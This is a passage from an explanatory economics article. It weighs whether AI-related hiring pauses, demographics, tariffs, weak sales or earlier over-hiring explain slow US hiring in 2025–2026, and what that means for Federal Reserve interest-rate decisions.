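The slowdown in labor force growth is a better measure of the change, and it is still very large for a two-year period. Board economists estimate that annual growth fell by about 1.8 million people between 2024 and 2026, or roughly 150,000 fewer people added each month.

Aging accounts for little of the slowdown in labor force growth. More than nine-tenths of the slowdown comes from slower growth in the adult population, which mainly reflects immigration. The rest comes from a falling trend in participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. Retirement lowers participation, but it has done so since the first baby boomers reached retirement age around 2008. The falling trend took 0.45 percentage points off labor force growth in 2010 and only 0.11 points in 2026. Schmid called aging "slow moving and predictable",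 which makes it a poor explanation for a sudden change.

### How many new jobs does the economy need?

When the labor force grows more slowly, breakeven job growth falls. In an illustrative example with round numbers close to the real ones, a country has 275 million adults, and their number grows by 0.4 percent in a year. Participation falls from 62.5 to 62.3 percent, and unemployment stays at 4.4 percent.

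| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 275,000,000 | 276,100,000 |
| Participation | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Labor force | 171,875,000 | 172,010,000 |
| People with jobs, at 4.4% unemployment | 164,310,000 | 164,440,000 |

The country has 1.1 million more adults over the year but needs only about 130,000 more jobs, or 11,000 a month. If the participation rate had stayed at 62.5 percent, it would have needed 55,000 a month. So a fall of 0.2 percentage points in participation reduces the number of jobs the economy needs to add by four-fifths.

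The Board economists make much the same calculation using trends in population and participation. They estimate that breakeven growth peaked at about 167,000 jobs a month in late 2023 and fell to 57,000 by the end of 2025. They projected that it would decline from 36,000 a month in the first quarter of 2026 to 5,000 in the fourth.

With a benchmark so close to zero, a month of job losses no longer means much. The government estimates payrolls from a sample of employers. If the true gain were 36,000, sampling error alone would put the estimate between a loss of 86,000 and a gain of 158,000 nine times out of ten. The loss of 92,000 jobs reported on the morning of Schmid's remark was just outside that range, and adding back the workers on strike puts it inside. Murray and Vidangos wrote that one or more monthly losses as large as 100,000 "would not be unusual" in 2026, according to Axios' *The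 labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026).

Other estimates differ because nobody knows exactly how many immigrants are arriving or leaving. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 87,000 jobs a month for 2026. The low figure is based on 77,000 more immigrants leaving than arriving each month, and the high one on a net gain of 48,000. Even for 2022 to 2024, breakeven figures differed by up to 66,000 jobs a month depending on which official population estimate was used, according to the Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026).

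Cheremukhin and colleagues put breakeven job growth at about −3,000 a month from August to December 2025, so employers could have cut a few jobs without raising unemployment. Their estimate uses actual changes in labor force participation. But some people may stop looking for work because hiring is weak, and counting them as a smaller supply of workers makes a weak labor market look balanced. With participation held constant, they estimated breakeven growth at about 30,000 a month.

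But discouraged workers do not seem to be the main reason for the fall in participation. In March 2026, 80.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs, the same as the 2024 average, according to Employ America's *estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*. Few people in this age group are retired or still studying, so a general shortage of jobs should have lowered that figure.

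Job growth in 2025 still looks too low on the Board economists' figures. Breakeven growth averaged about 87,000 jobs a month, and employers added about 15,000. The shortfall for the year was roughly 860,000 jobs, or half a percent of the labor force. Unemployment rose by about as much, from 4.0 percent in January to 4.5 percent in November, according to *Economic Outlook and the Labor Market*, a speech by the Fed's vice chair (Jefferson, 2026). The close match is partly luck, since payrolls and unemployment come from different surveys. But the Chicago Fed also found that job growth was below breakeven in 2025. It was above breakeven in the second quarter of 2026.

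### Fewer workers or fewer jobs?

Job growth slows both when fewer people want to work and when employers want fewer workers, but wages, vacancies and quits should differ between the two cases. If workers become scarce, employers compete for them, so wages rise faster, vacancies stay open, and people can quit more safely because another job is easy to find. Workers compete for jobs instead if employers want fewer of them. In November 2025, Waller used most of these differences as a test in *The Case for Continuing Rate Cuts* (Waller, 2025).

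| | Supply of workers falls more | Demand for workers falls more |
|---|---|---|
| Job growth | Slows | Slows |
| Unemployment | Falls | Rises |
| Wages | Rise faster | Rise more slowly |
| Vacancies | Rise | Fall |
| Quits | Rise | Fall |
| Finding workers | Becomes harder | Becomes easier |

Waller concluded that demand for workers had fallen more than supply. He saw no acceleration in wages and no rise in vacancies or quits, and fewer small businesses said jobs were hard to fill. He agreed that the supply of workers had fallen too, but thought this was hiding how much demand had weakened. The test is imperfect because immigrants are also customers. When fewer arrive, landlords and grocers have less business and may need fewer staff, so lower immigration can reduce demand for workers as well as supply.

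On 23 February 2026, Waller said that all the data for the past year suggested that demand for labor was falling more than supply, according to headlines collected by Metals Mine. In his prepared text, *Labor Market Data* (Waller, 2026), he wrote that the labor force had grown by 2.9 million in 2025 while payrolls had barely grown. The 2.9 million figure probably exaggerates the gap, because it is more than twice the Board economists' estimate of 1.3 million. It is higher perhaps because the government updates its population figures each January and can add people who arrived in earlier years.

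By 17 April, Waller had changed his mind about how many jobs the economy needed to add, and thought this breakeven growth was close to zero. He said he would have to get used to low payroll numbers, and that even several months of job losses might not signal a recession. He still thought the labor market was weak, because vacancies were edging down and unemployed people were taking longer to find work. Ten days earlier, Jefferson had said that labor supply and demand had both eased in 2025, and that demand had eased more.

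By the autumn, Waller wanted higher interest rates to bring down inflation, even though hiring was subdued, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Waller Urges Further Rate Hikes With PCE Inflation at 3.6%* (2026). He still questioned whether a "stable" labor market was a "healthy" one, Koroes (2026) reported in *Waller rules out using balance sheet as he floats 50bp hike*.

Waller's test gives a different result for 2026 than for 2025. Over the year to October, vacancies and quits rose, and unemployment was down to 4.2 percent in September. Businesses in Schmid's district were complaining of staff shortages by then. Demand for workers had probably stopped falling, although it is hard to tell a recovery in demand from a tighter supply of workers, since both raise vacancies and quits.

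Waller's argument weakens the demographic half of Schmid's claim more than the AI half. A business that stops hiring while it thinks about AI has reduced its demand for workers, so its pause would appear in the right-hand column of the table. In November, Waller suggested that many companies might be cutting jobs, or not replacing people who left, because of "actual or anticipated productivity gains from AI". But several other things could also have reduced demand.

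### Weak sales

Weak sales seem an unlikely cause at first, because the economy grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.5 percent in the third quarter, when job growth had already stalled. Waller found growth without new jobs baffling. *Below zero*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber (2026), quotes him as saying that he had never before seen an economy "growing like this, and zero job growth".

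But most businesses saw little of that growth. Schmid said in his Denver speech that consumer spending contributed 1.8 percentage points of the 2.2 percent, and that about two-thirds of those 1.8 points came from health care, medicines and social care for the elderly. Everything else consumers buy contributed only about 0.6 points. Business investment mostly went into data centers and related projects, according to Waller, and AI-related companies employed less than 3 percent of workers between 2021 and 2024.

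Retailers also told Waller that richer customers kept spending while low- and middle-income customers bought less or switched to cheaper goods. The bottom 60 percent of households by income account for 45 percent of consumer spending, so a business that depends on them could face weak sales even while the economy grows. This would explain why Oklahoma's employers blamed low expected sales growth more than anything else.

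Inflation was about 3 percent, but that doesn't rule out weak demand at many businesses. Schmid took it as a sign that demand was outpacing supply across much of the economy, and businesses with too few customers do usually struggle to raise prices. However, tariffs were also raising prices, and Waller estimated that inflation would have been close to 2 percent without them.

Companies can also meet higher sales without hiring if each worker produces more. Rugaber noted that businesses may have learned during the pandemic to manage with fewer people, which would be a lasting reason for weak hiring even without AI.

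### Tariffs and the Iran conflict

Tariffs could slow hiring in two ways. A company unsure what its imports will cost next year has a reason to delay hiring, as does one unsure about AI. A company that pays the tariff without raising its prices also has less money for staff. Waller suspected that importers and foreign exporters were absorbing a sizable share of the cost to keep their customers.

The new tariffs began in April 2025, and job creation stalled from May to August, so the timing fits. From late spring, businesses told Waller that they were holding off on hiring for various reasons. Official figures at the time showed a healthy gain of 150,000 jobs a month in the second quarter, but the government later cut this to 64,000. The businesses had been right, which supports the kind of evidence Schmid relies on. That evidence is less useful for explaining why hiring slowed, because a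 company can know that it has stopped hiring without knowing which of several worries caused it to stop.

Tariffs cannot explain the earlier slowdown, since the hires rate had fallen to roughly its current level by the middle of 2024. In December 2025, Waller thought it was hard to say that tariffs had caused even that year's weakness in the job market, according to investingLive's *Fed's Waller* (2025). The Supreme Court overturned a large share of the tariffs on 20 February 2026, but the administration planned to bring back at least some of them under other laws. Uncertainty about trade therefore continued, so the ruling did not test whether companies had been waiting only for certainty before hiring.

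The conflict with Iran, which began on 28 February, a week before Schmid's remark, could have made employers more cautious afterward. By mid-April, gasoline prices had risen by more than a third, to $4.10 a gallon, and oil had risen from $61 a barrel at the start of the year to about $95. But the conflict began too late to explain the pause Schmid had described in November, or the job losses reported on the morning of his remark, because the February payroll count covers the middle of the month.

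Waller worried that companies that were already neither hiring nor firing might start laying people off if expensive energy led households to spend less. He said employers were "walking a tightrope" between their memory of how hard it had been to find workers and their doubts about the economy. Widespread layoffs did not follow, and layoffs in October were lower than a year earlier. The low-hire, low-fire labor market outlasted the shock, though the conflict may have kept some employers from hiring.

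### Earlier over-hiring

Over-hiring fits the early part of the slowdown better than tariffs or AI do. Employers hired unusually fast in 2021 and early 2022, and many ended up with more workers than they needed. They could then cut back by not replacing those who left. In February, Waller said companies were starting to shed workers after hiring too many, which suggests that some were still correcting for over-hiring four years later.

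His tightrope comparison explains why it might take so long. Employers that had struggled to find staff after the pandemic were reluctant to let them go, even when demand softened. A company that has too many workers but won't lay any off will report few hires and few layoffs, just like one that is pausing hiring because of AI.

Still, over-hiring should correct itself fairly quickly. About 2 percent of American workers quit each month, so if a company with 10 percent too many workers replaced nobody, it would be back to the right size in about five months. It would take longer in industries where few people quit, or if the company replaced some of those who left. Over-hiring in 2021 could easily have held down hiring in 2023, but it is a weak explanation for slow hiring in 2026 unless companies have since found that they need even fewer people.

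### How aging can raise hiring

Aging reduces the number of workers, but it also creates jobs in health care, because people need much more care once they reach 75. The share of Americans over that age rose by almost 20 percent in five years, and Schmid said it would nearly double between 2020 and 2040, to 12 percent of the population. Health care and social assistance added 693,000 jobs in 2025, including 300,000 in home health care and services for the elderly. The whole economy added only 181,000, so all other industries together lost 512,000.

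Weak demand outside health care better explains those losses in 2025 than the possibility that health care was drawing scarce workers away from other employers. Schmid noted that health care wages were rising far faster than before the pandemic, as one would expect if hospitals and care companies had to attract people from elsewhere. But the employers losing those workers should then have found it harder to fill jobs, and Waller reported that small businesses were finding it easier.

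Retirement also creates vacancies. If employers replaced all 4 million people who Schmid said were retiring each year, they would have to hire about 330,000 people a month, or about 6 percent of all hiring in the country. Some would promote a current employee instead, but they would then have to fill that person's old job or do without it. An aging workforce can therefore have low job growth and still have plenty of hiring.

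This is why population trends explain job growth much better than they explain hiring. Between 2019 and the end of 2026, the Board economists' estimate of breakeven growth fell by about 72,000 jobs a month. The fall in the hires rate over the same period amounts to about 800,000 hires a month. The smaller number of new workers directly accounts for less than a tenth of that. Newcomers often change jobs several times before they settle, but even if each one accounted for three hires, the share would be only about a quarter. An aging workforce also lowers hiring, because older workers change jobs less often, but the workforce ages too slowly for this to explain much of a drop that began in 2022.

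Hiring has fallen mostly because fewer people have quit or lost their jobs, leaving employers with fewer workers to replace. People are less likely to quit when hiring is slow, so a slowdown can continue after its original cause has gone. This one may have started because employers had too many workers in 2022, and tariffs, weak sales or AI may only have prolonged it.

Retirements could also make a pause over AI more visible. A company rarely rethinks a job while someone is doing it well, but it has to decide what to do when that person retires. With so many people retiring, more employers have to decide what skills the next person should have, which is the question Schmid described. If they leave the job empty while they decide, both aging and AI have reduced hiring. The data on hires cannot show how often this happens.

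## What would the claim mean for interest rates?

If AI is behind the weak hiring, the Federal Reserve has less reason to cut interest rates, because cheaper borrowing doesn't help employers work out what skills they need. Schmid made a version of this argument when he voted against a rate cut in October 2025. The argument is stronger if AI has permanently changed the demand for workers than if businesses are only waiting, as he said in March 2026. By December 2026 inflation was the bigger worry, and the Fed had begun raising rates.

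### Schmid's vote against a cut

Congress has given the Fed two goals, stable prices and full employment. The FOMC pursues both mainly by setting a target range for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. When it lowers the range, other loans become cheaper, people and businesses spend more, and companies hire to meet the extra demand. The extra spending can also push inflation above the Fed's 2 percent target.

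On 29 October 2025, the committee cut the range by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Schmid wanted to leave it unchanged and explained why two days later in *Dissent Statement by Jeff Schmid* (2025). He thought the stresses in the labor market "more likely than not arise from structural changes in technology and demographics", so he expected the cut to do little to relieve them. But he thought it could have a longer-lasting effect on inflation if people began to doubt that the Fed was committed to its target, since businesses that expect higher inflation tend to raise their own prices.

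He also doubted that the economy needed help. He thought the labor market was largely in balance and that interest rates were restraining spending only modestly. Share prices were near record highs, companies could borrow on easy terms, and investment was growing strongly even though it is sensitive to interest rates. Inflation had been above target for more than four years.

If a quarter-point cut is too small to create many jobs, it is probably too small to raise inflation much either. Schmid's answer was that a small cut could badly damage the Fed's credibility. That is possible, but he acknowledged that most measures of expected inflation had not risen. He took "small comfort" from this because he sees expectations as the result of the Fed's decisions rather than a guide to them.

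The statement does not mention AI by name or a pause in hiring. It also groups technology with demographics, so the argument could hold even if AI mattered little. So few people were joining the labor force that the economy needed few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, whatever businesses thought about AI.

### The case for cutting in March

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told bankers on 5 March 2026 that the labor market was showing more signs of stabilizing, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Bowman Sees More Signs US Labor Market Stabilizing* (2026). The next day, after the government reported the loss of 92,000 jobs, she said the labor market "could use some support from our policy rate", according to CoinGape's *Fed Vice Chair Michelle Bowman Calls for More Rate Cuts*. She wanted three quarter-point cuts in 2026, returning to the number she had forecast in a January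 speech published by the Federal Reserve.

Fed governor Stephen Miran went further, telling CNBC that day, "I think that we don’t have an inflation problem," according to The MortgagePoint's *Fed’s Miran*. He thought the neutral interest rate, which neither boosts the economy nor holds it back, was about a percentage point below the current range. Fed officials' consensus estimate was around 3.1 percent, which implied two more quarter-point cuts. Miran had dissented at every meeting since September 2025. In October, he wanted a cut twice as large as the one the Fed made, while Schmid wanted none.

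Miran argued that some of the inflation came from how the government measures prices. Investment management fees, for example, are often a percentage of the assets, so they rise with the stock market even if the percentage stays the same. He also expected the rise in oil prices to be a one-off. But even he cautioned against reading too much into one month's jobs report, as Harrison and Cooper (2026) noted in *U.S. Employment Insight*.

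The FOMC left its target range for interest rates at 3.5 to 3.75 percent on 18 March. Its members' typical forecast was one cut in 2026, according to Derby (2026). Two days later, Bowman differed from Schmid, saying the businesses she spoke to were using AI to make their staff more productive rather than to replace them. Rate cuts would not fix the job losses if technology had caused them, but cheaper borrowing might persuade companies to hire if they were waiting for clarity about the economy, according to Briefs' *The Fed's Bowman Seeks 3 More Rates Cuts* (2026).

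Bowman and Schmid therefore agreed about what rate cuts cannot do, and also that AI was not replacing many workers. They disagreed about why employers were holding back, and both relied heavily on what businesses told them. The Kansas City Fed's surveys supported Bowman's explanation more than Schmid's, because employers in his district most often blamed weak sales.

### Could cheaper borrowing end a pause?

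Bowman's distinction leaves out a company that is waiting for clarity about AI, since it hasn't lost jobs to technology and isn't waiting for news about the economy.

The invented company deciding whether to hire an analyst now or in a year is in this position. If it hires now, it loses a net $5,000 in the first year and gains an average of $20,000 after that. If it waits, it gains the same average $20,000 without the first-year loss.

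To allow for interest, the company divides money it expects in a year by one plus the interest rate. At 4 percent, hiring now is worth −$5,000 + $20,000 ÷ 1.04, or $14,231, and waiting is worth $20,000 ÷ 1.04, or $19,231. If the rate is cut to 3.75 percent, the values rise to $14,277 and $19,277. Both increase by $46, so waiting is still worth $5,000 more. The increases are equal because hiring costs as much as dismissal and the role has an even chance of surviving. Under other plausible assumptions, the cut would still change the gap only slightly.

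A cut could also help by bringing the company more customers. If extra orders raised the analyst's first-year surplus above $20,000, the company would hire at once. But the surplus is $15,000, so it would have to grow by more than a third, which is a lot to expect from a quarter-point cut.

In Nicholas Bloom's model, a modest improvement in sales leads fewer companies to hire when uncertainty is high. This also supports Schmid's view that a small rate cut would achieve little, even if the hiring pause is temporary rather than structural.

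However, a rate cut could increase hiring even if the companies that are pausing don't respond to it. A builder or a restaurant with no doubts about AI may hire more when its customers can borrow at lower rates. A cut could also limit the wider damage from a pause. A graduate whom a bank decides not to hire has less to spend, so local shops sell less and may need fewer staff. The Fed can support spending at those shops even though it can't resolve the bank's uncertainty about AI.

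A rate cut can take a year or more to have its full effect, but Schmid expected the pause to reverse somewhat within two or three quarters. The extra spending might arrive just as employers were catching up on delayed hiring, and push up wages and prices. This makes a short pause a poor reason to cut rates, though Schmid gave a different argument against cutting in his dissent.

### Barr's warning

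Fed governor Michael Barr warned in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (17 February 2026) that AI could raise unemployment in a way that lower interest rates would not fix. He said unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy if AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs. He added that policymakers might struggle to tell structural changes from cyclical ones as they happened, and that some parts of the labor market might face structural change while others did not.

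Barr did not say that this had happened. He described three possible futures: gradual adoption of AI, a "jobless boom" in which AI quickly takes over many occupations, and a stall in which the technology disappoints. The evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best. He expected the disruption to be painful but fairly short.

A small change in the level of unemployment that counts as healthy makes a large difference to policy. Suppose unemployment is 4.4 percent, as it was in February 2026. If the healthy level is 4 percent, nearly 700,000 unemployed people could have jobs without adding to inflation. If AI has raised the healthy level to 4.4 percent, a rate cut aimed at employing those people would mostly raise prices, even though the Fed sees the same unemployment rate in both cases.

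| Cause of weak hiring | If the Fed cuts rates | If the Fed does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak spending | Companies hire people who would otherwise be out of work | People stay out of work needlessly |
| AI has permanently reduced the need for some skills | Spending rises faster than output, which adds to inflation | Unemployment stays high until people retrain or new kinds of jobs appear |
| Businesses are pausing because of AI | Little direct effect, and the extra spending may arrive after the pause ends | Hiring stays low until businesses know more, and the lost income may weaken other businesses |

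In his Denver speech of 3 March, according to the Kansas City Fed's text, Schmid said that one extra percentage point of inflation, other things being equal, reduces the purchasing power of American households' income by close to $300 billion. That is a little over $2,000 per household. The figure doesn't account for any pay increases that come with higher inflation, but it shows why he gives so much weight to inflation, which affects everyone, while needless unemployment harms fewer people more severely.

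Fighting inflation late can also lead to job losses. Isabel Schnabel (2026) of the European Central Bank pointed out that many central banks tried to keep unemployment low in the 1960s and 1970s. Inflation rose sharply, and the tightening needed to control it caused unemployment to surge. Those central banks made the mistake for years, though, so their experience is a stronger argument against a long series of rate cuts than against a single one.

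Job vacancies can help distinguish weak spending from structural change. When spending is weak, companies advertise fewer jobs and unemployment rises. When workers lack the skills employers want, vacancies and unemployment can both be high. Between 2019 and December 2025, vacancies fell and unemployment rose, which looks like weak spending. By the autumn of 2026, both were above their 2019 levels, which looks more like a skills mismatch.

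This test would have favored Bowman in March, but it cannot tell weak spending from a pause, which also reduces vacancies.

The FOMC did not make the cuts that Bowman and Miran wanted, and unemployment fell anyway. Holding rates therefore looks sensible in hindsight, but this does not prove that cuts are useless. The committee had cut rates by three-quarters of a point in late 2025, and Bowman expected those cuts to keep supporting growth in 2026. They may have helped reduce unemployment, but not by increasing hiring much, since hiring barely rose between December 2025 and October 2026.

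### Was AI letting companies produce more with fewer hires?

Companies increased their output in 2025 while adding hardly any workers. According to the Kansas City Fed, Schmid said in Albuquerque on 11 February that output per hour had risen more quickly in the third quarter of 2025 than at any time in the 2010s. This could mean that AI was already doing work that companies would otherwise have hired people to do.

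If so, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Two of Schmid's staff, Nida Cakir Melek and Sydney Miller, examined this in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study. Schmid said productivity had grown faster in industries that used AI more intensively, but that the relationship was "fairly weak".

He gave more credit to the fall in churn. After the pandemic, companies spent time and money recruiting and training people who soon left. Once fewer people were quitting, employees had time to become good at their jobs. On this account, slow hiring helped raise productivity, whereas in the AI explanation, higher productivity allowed companies to hire less.

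To see how large this effect could be, suppose a company has 100 jobs and each new employee produces half as much as an experienced one for the first six months. The company then loses a quarter of a year's work with each replacement. If it replaces 30 people a year, it loses 7.5 years of work and produces as much as 92.5 experienced workers. If it replaces only 20, it loses 5 years and produces as much as 95, so output per worker is 2.7 percent higher without any AI. The gain happens once, and it disappears if turnover returns to its old level. Schmid also said it was unclear whether the recent productivity growth would continue.

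The weak link between AI and productivity counts against the idea that AI already lets companies in general manage with fewer people. It is much weaker evidence against Schmid's claim about a pause, because a company that is still working out what to do with AI may not have gained anything from it yet. A pause would raise productivity in the way he described, by leaving companies with fewer beginners to train. But slow hiring for any other reason would do the same, so the productivity figures do not help identify the cause.

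Industry averages could also hide gains at individual companies, and the benefits of AI may come later. Barr cited research that found manufacturers' productivity fell when they first adopted AI, while they adjusted, and rose later at those that persisted. He also pointed out that productivity had been growing strongly since the pandemic, when a shortage of workers led companies to invest in labor-saving technology. In a Census Bureau survey in December 2025, only 17 percent of businesses said they used AI.

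Schmid returned to AI's effect on hiring in a speech on 29 May. According to the Kansas City Fed, he said his contacts' reports did not suggest that AI was replacing workers, but anecdotal evidence was "more supportive" of the idea that it was depressing hiring. He said many companies were excited about producing more without adding staff. In March, he had given a different reason, uncertainty about skills.

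He then said that most industries had reduced their headcount over the past year regardless of how much AI they had adopted. He suggested broader causes, including earlier over-hiring and slow growth in the labor force. These remarks suggest that AI was not the main reason for weak hiring across the economy, although it could still have affected some hiring decisions, and companies that had not adopted it could still have paused hiring.

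The source of the productivity gains matters for interest rates because an economy that can produce more can also absorb more spending without inflation. If the gains came mainly from lower turnover, they will run out and the Fed has little extra room to cut rates, but lasting gains from AI might give it more. *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* (Saphir and Schneider, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, originally thought AI could allow lower rates but has taken a more nuanced view since taking office.

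Barr doubted that even a successful AI boom would justify lower rates. Companies would want to borrow more to invest in AI, and households that expected higher pay might save less. Both would push up the neutral interest rate.

### Rising rates in late 2026

By August 2026, Schmid wanted higher interest rates. He said on 4 August that bringing inflation down to 2 percent would require tighter policy (Derby, 2026, *Fed’s Schmid calls for tighter monetary policy*). The Fed's target range was still 3.5 to 3.75 percent in late August (Once, 2026, *Fed rate policy may not be restrictive enough, Schmid warns*). The Fed then raised it by a quarter point and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy*). The range had been the same after the October 2025 cut, which Schmid opposed. Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack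 dissented in October 2026 in favor of another quarter-point increase (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hammack Favors Gradual Fed Hikes, Cites Firms’ Growing Willingness to Raise Prices*).

Consumer prices rose 3.6 percent in the year to September by the Fed's preferred measure, and 3.1 percent excluding food and energy. Schmid discussed inflation on 15 November at a credit union conference in Hawaii. He described the labor market as largely balanced, with wages growing around 3 percent and about one vacancy per job seeker, according to EconoTimes' *Kansas City Fed President Jeff Schmid Says Inflation Remains Too High* (2026).

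He attributed inflation to energy, durable goods, health care and the construction of AI infrastructure, not to the labor market. In a passage reprinted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Fed Honcho Shares EPIC Inflation Explanation* (2026), he said that personal computers cost 10 percent more than a year earlier, partly because of demand from AI, and that builders were competing for skilled workers and steel. He linked rising health care costs to the aging population. In March he had talked about AI and aging as influences on the labor market, and now he cited both as reasons for high inflation.

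Schmid did not recommend a particular rate decision, but he rejected the idea that the Fed's tools could not deal with this inflation, according to the Hong Kong site Now Finance. Although higher interest rates cannot produce oil or computer chips, he argued that supply disruptions raise prices more when demand is strong, and that the Fed can influence demand.

This reasoning weakens the argument in his dissent. If demand affects how much an oil shock raises prices, it should also affect how much a change in technology reduces employment. When spending is strong, workers who lose their jobs have a better chance of finding others. Schmid could reply that inflation above target left no room for stronger spending, but that argument would apply whatever was causing the weak hiring.

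The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also emphasised inflation, saying its direction should carry more weight in future rate decisions, EconoTimes reported on 14 November, the day after he gave the speech *New technology, old questions* (2026). On 19 November, he told a Brazilian central bank conference that building AI infrastructure was raising demand and inflation now, while productivity gains that might lower inflation would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He called shocks that affect demand and supply at different times especially challenging for policymakers, and said AI might eliminate some jobs while creating others, the Chinese site Sina Finance reported.

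Schneider also reported expectations of a quarter-point increase at the FOMC's meeting on 8 and 9 December. That would raise the range to 4–4.25 percent, where Schmid wanted to keep it in October 2025.

If lower interest rates would do little to end a hiring pause, higher rates should do little to prolong one directly. They could still prolong it indirectly by weakening sales, because a business that is unsure about AI loses less by leaving a job empty when it has fewer orders to fill.
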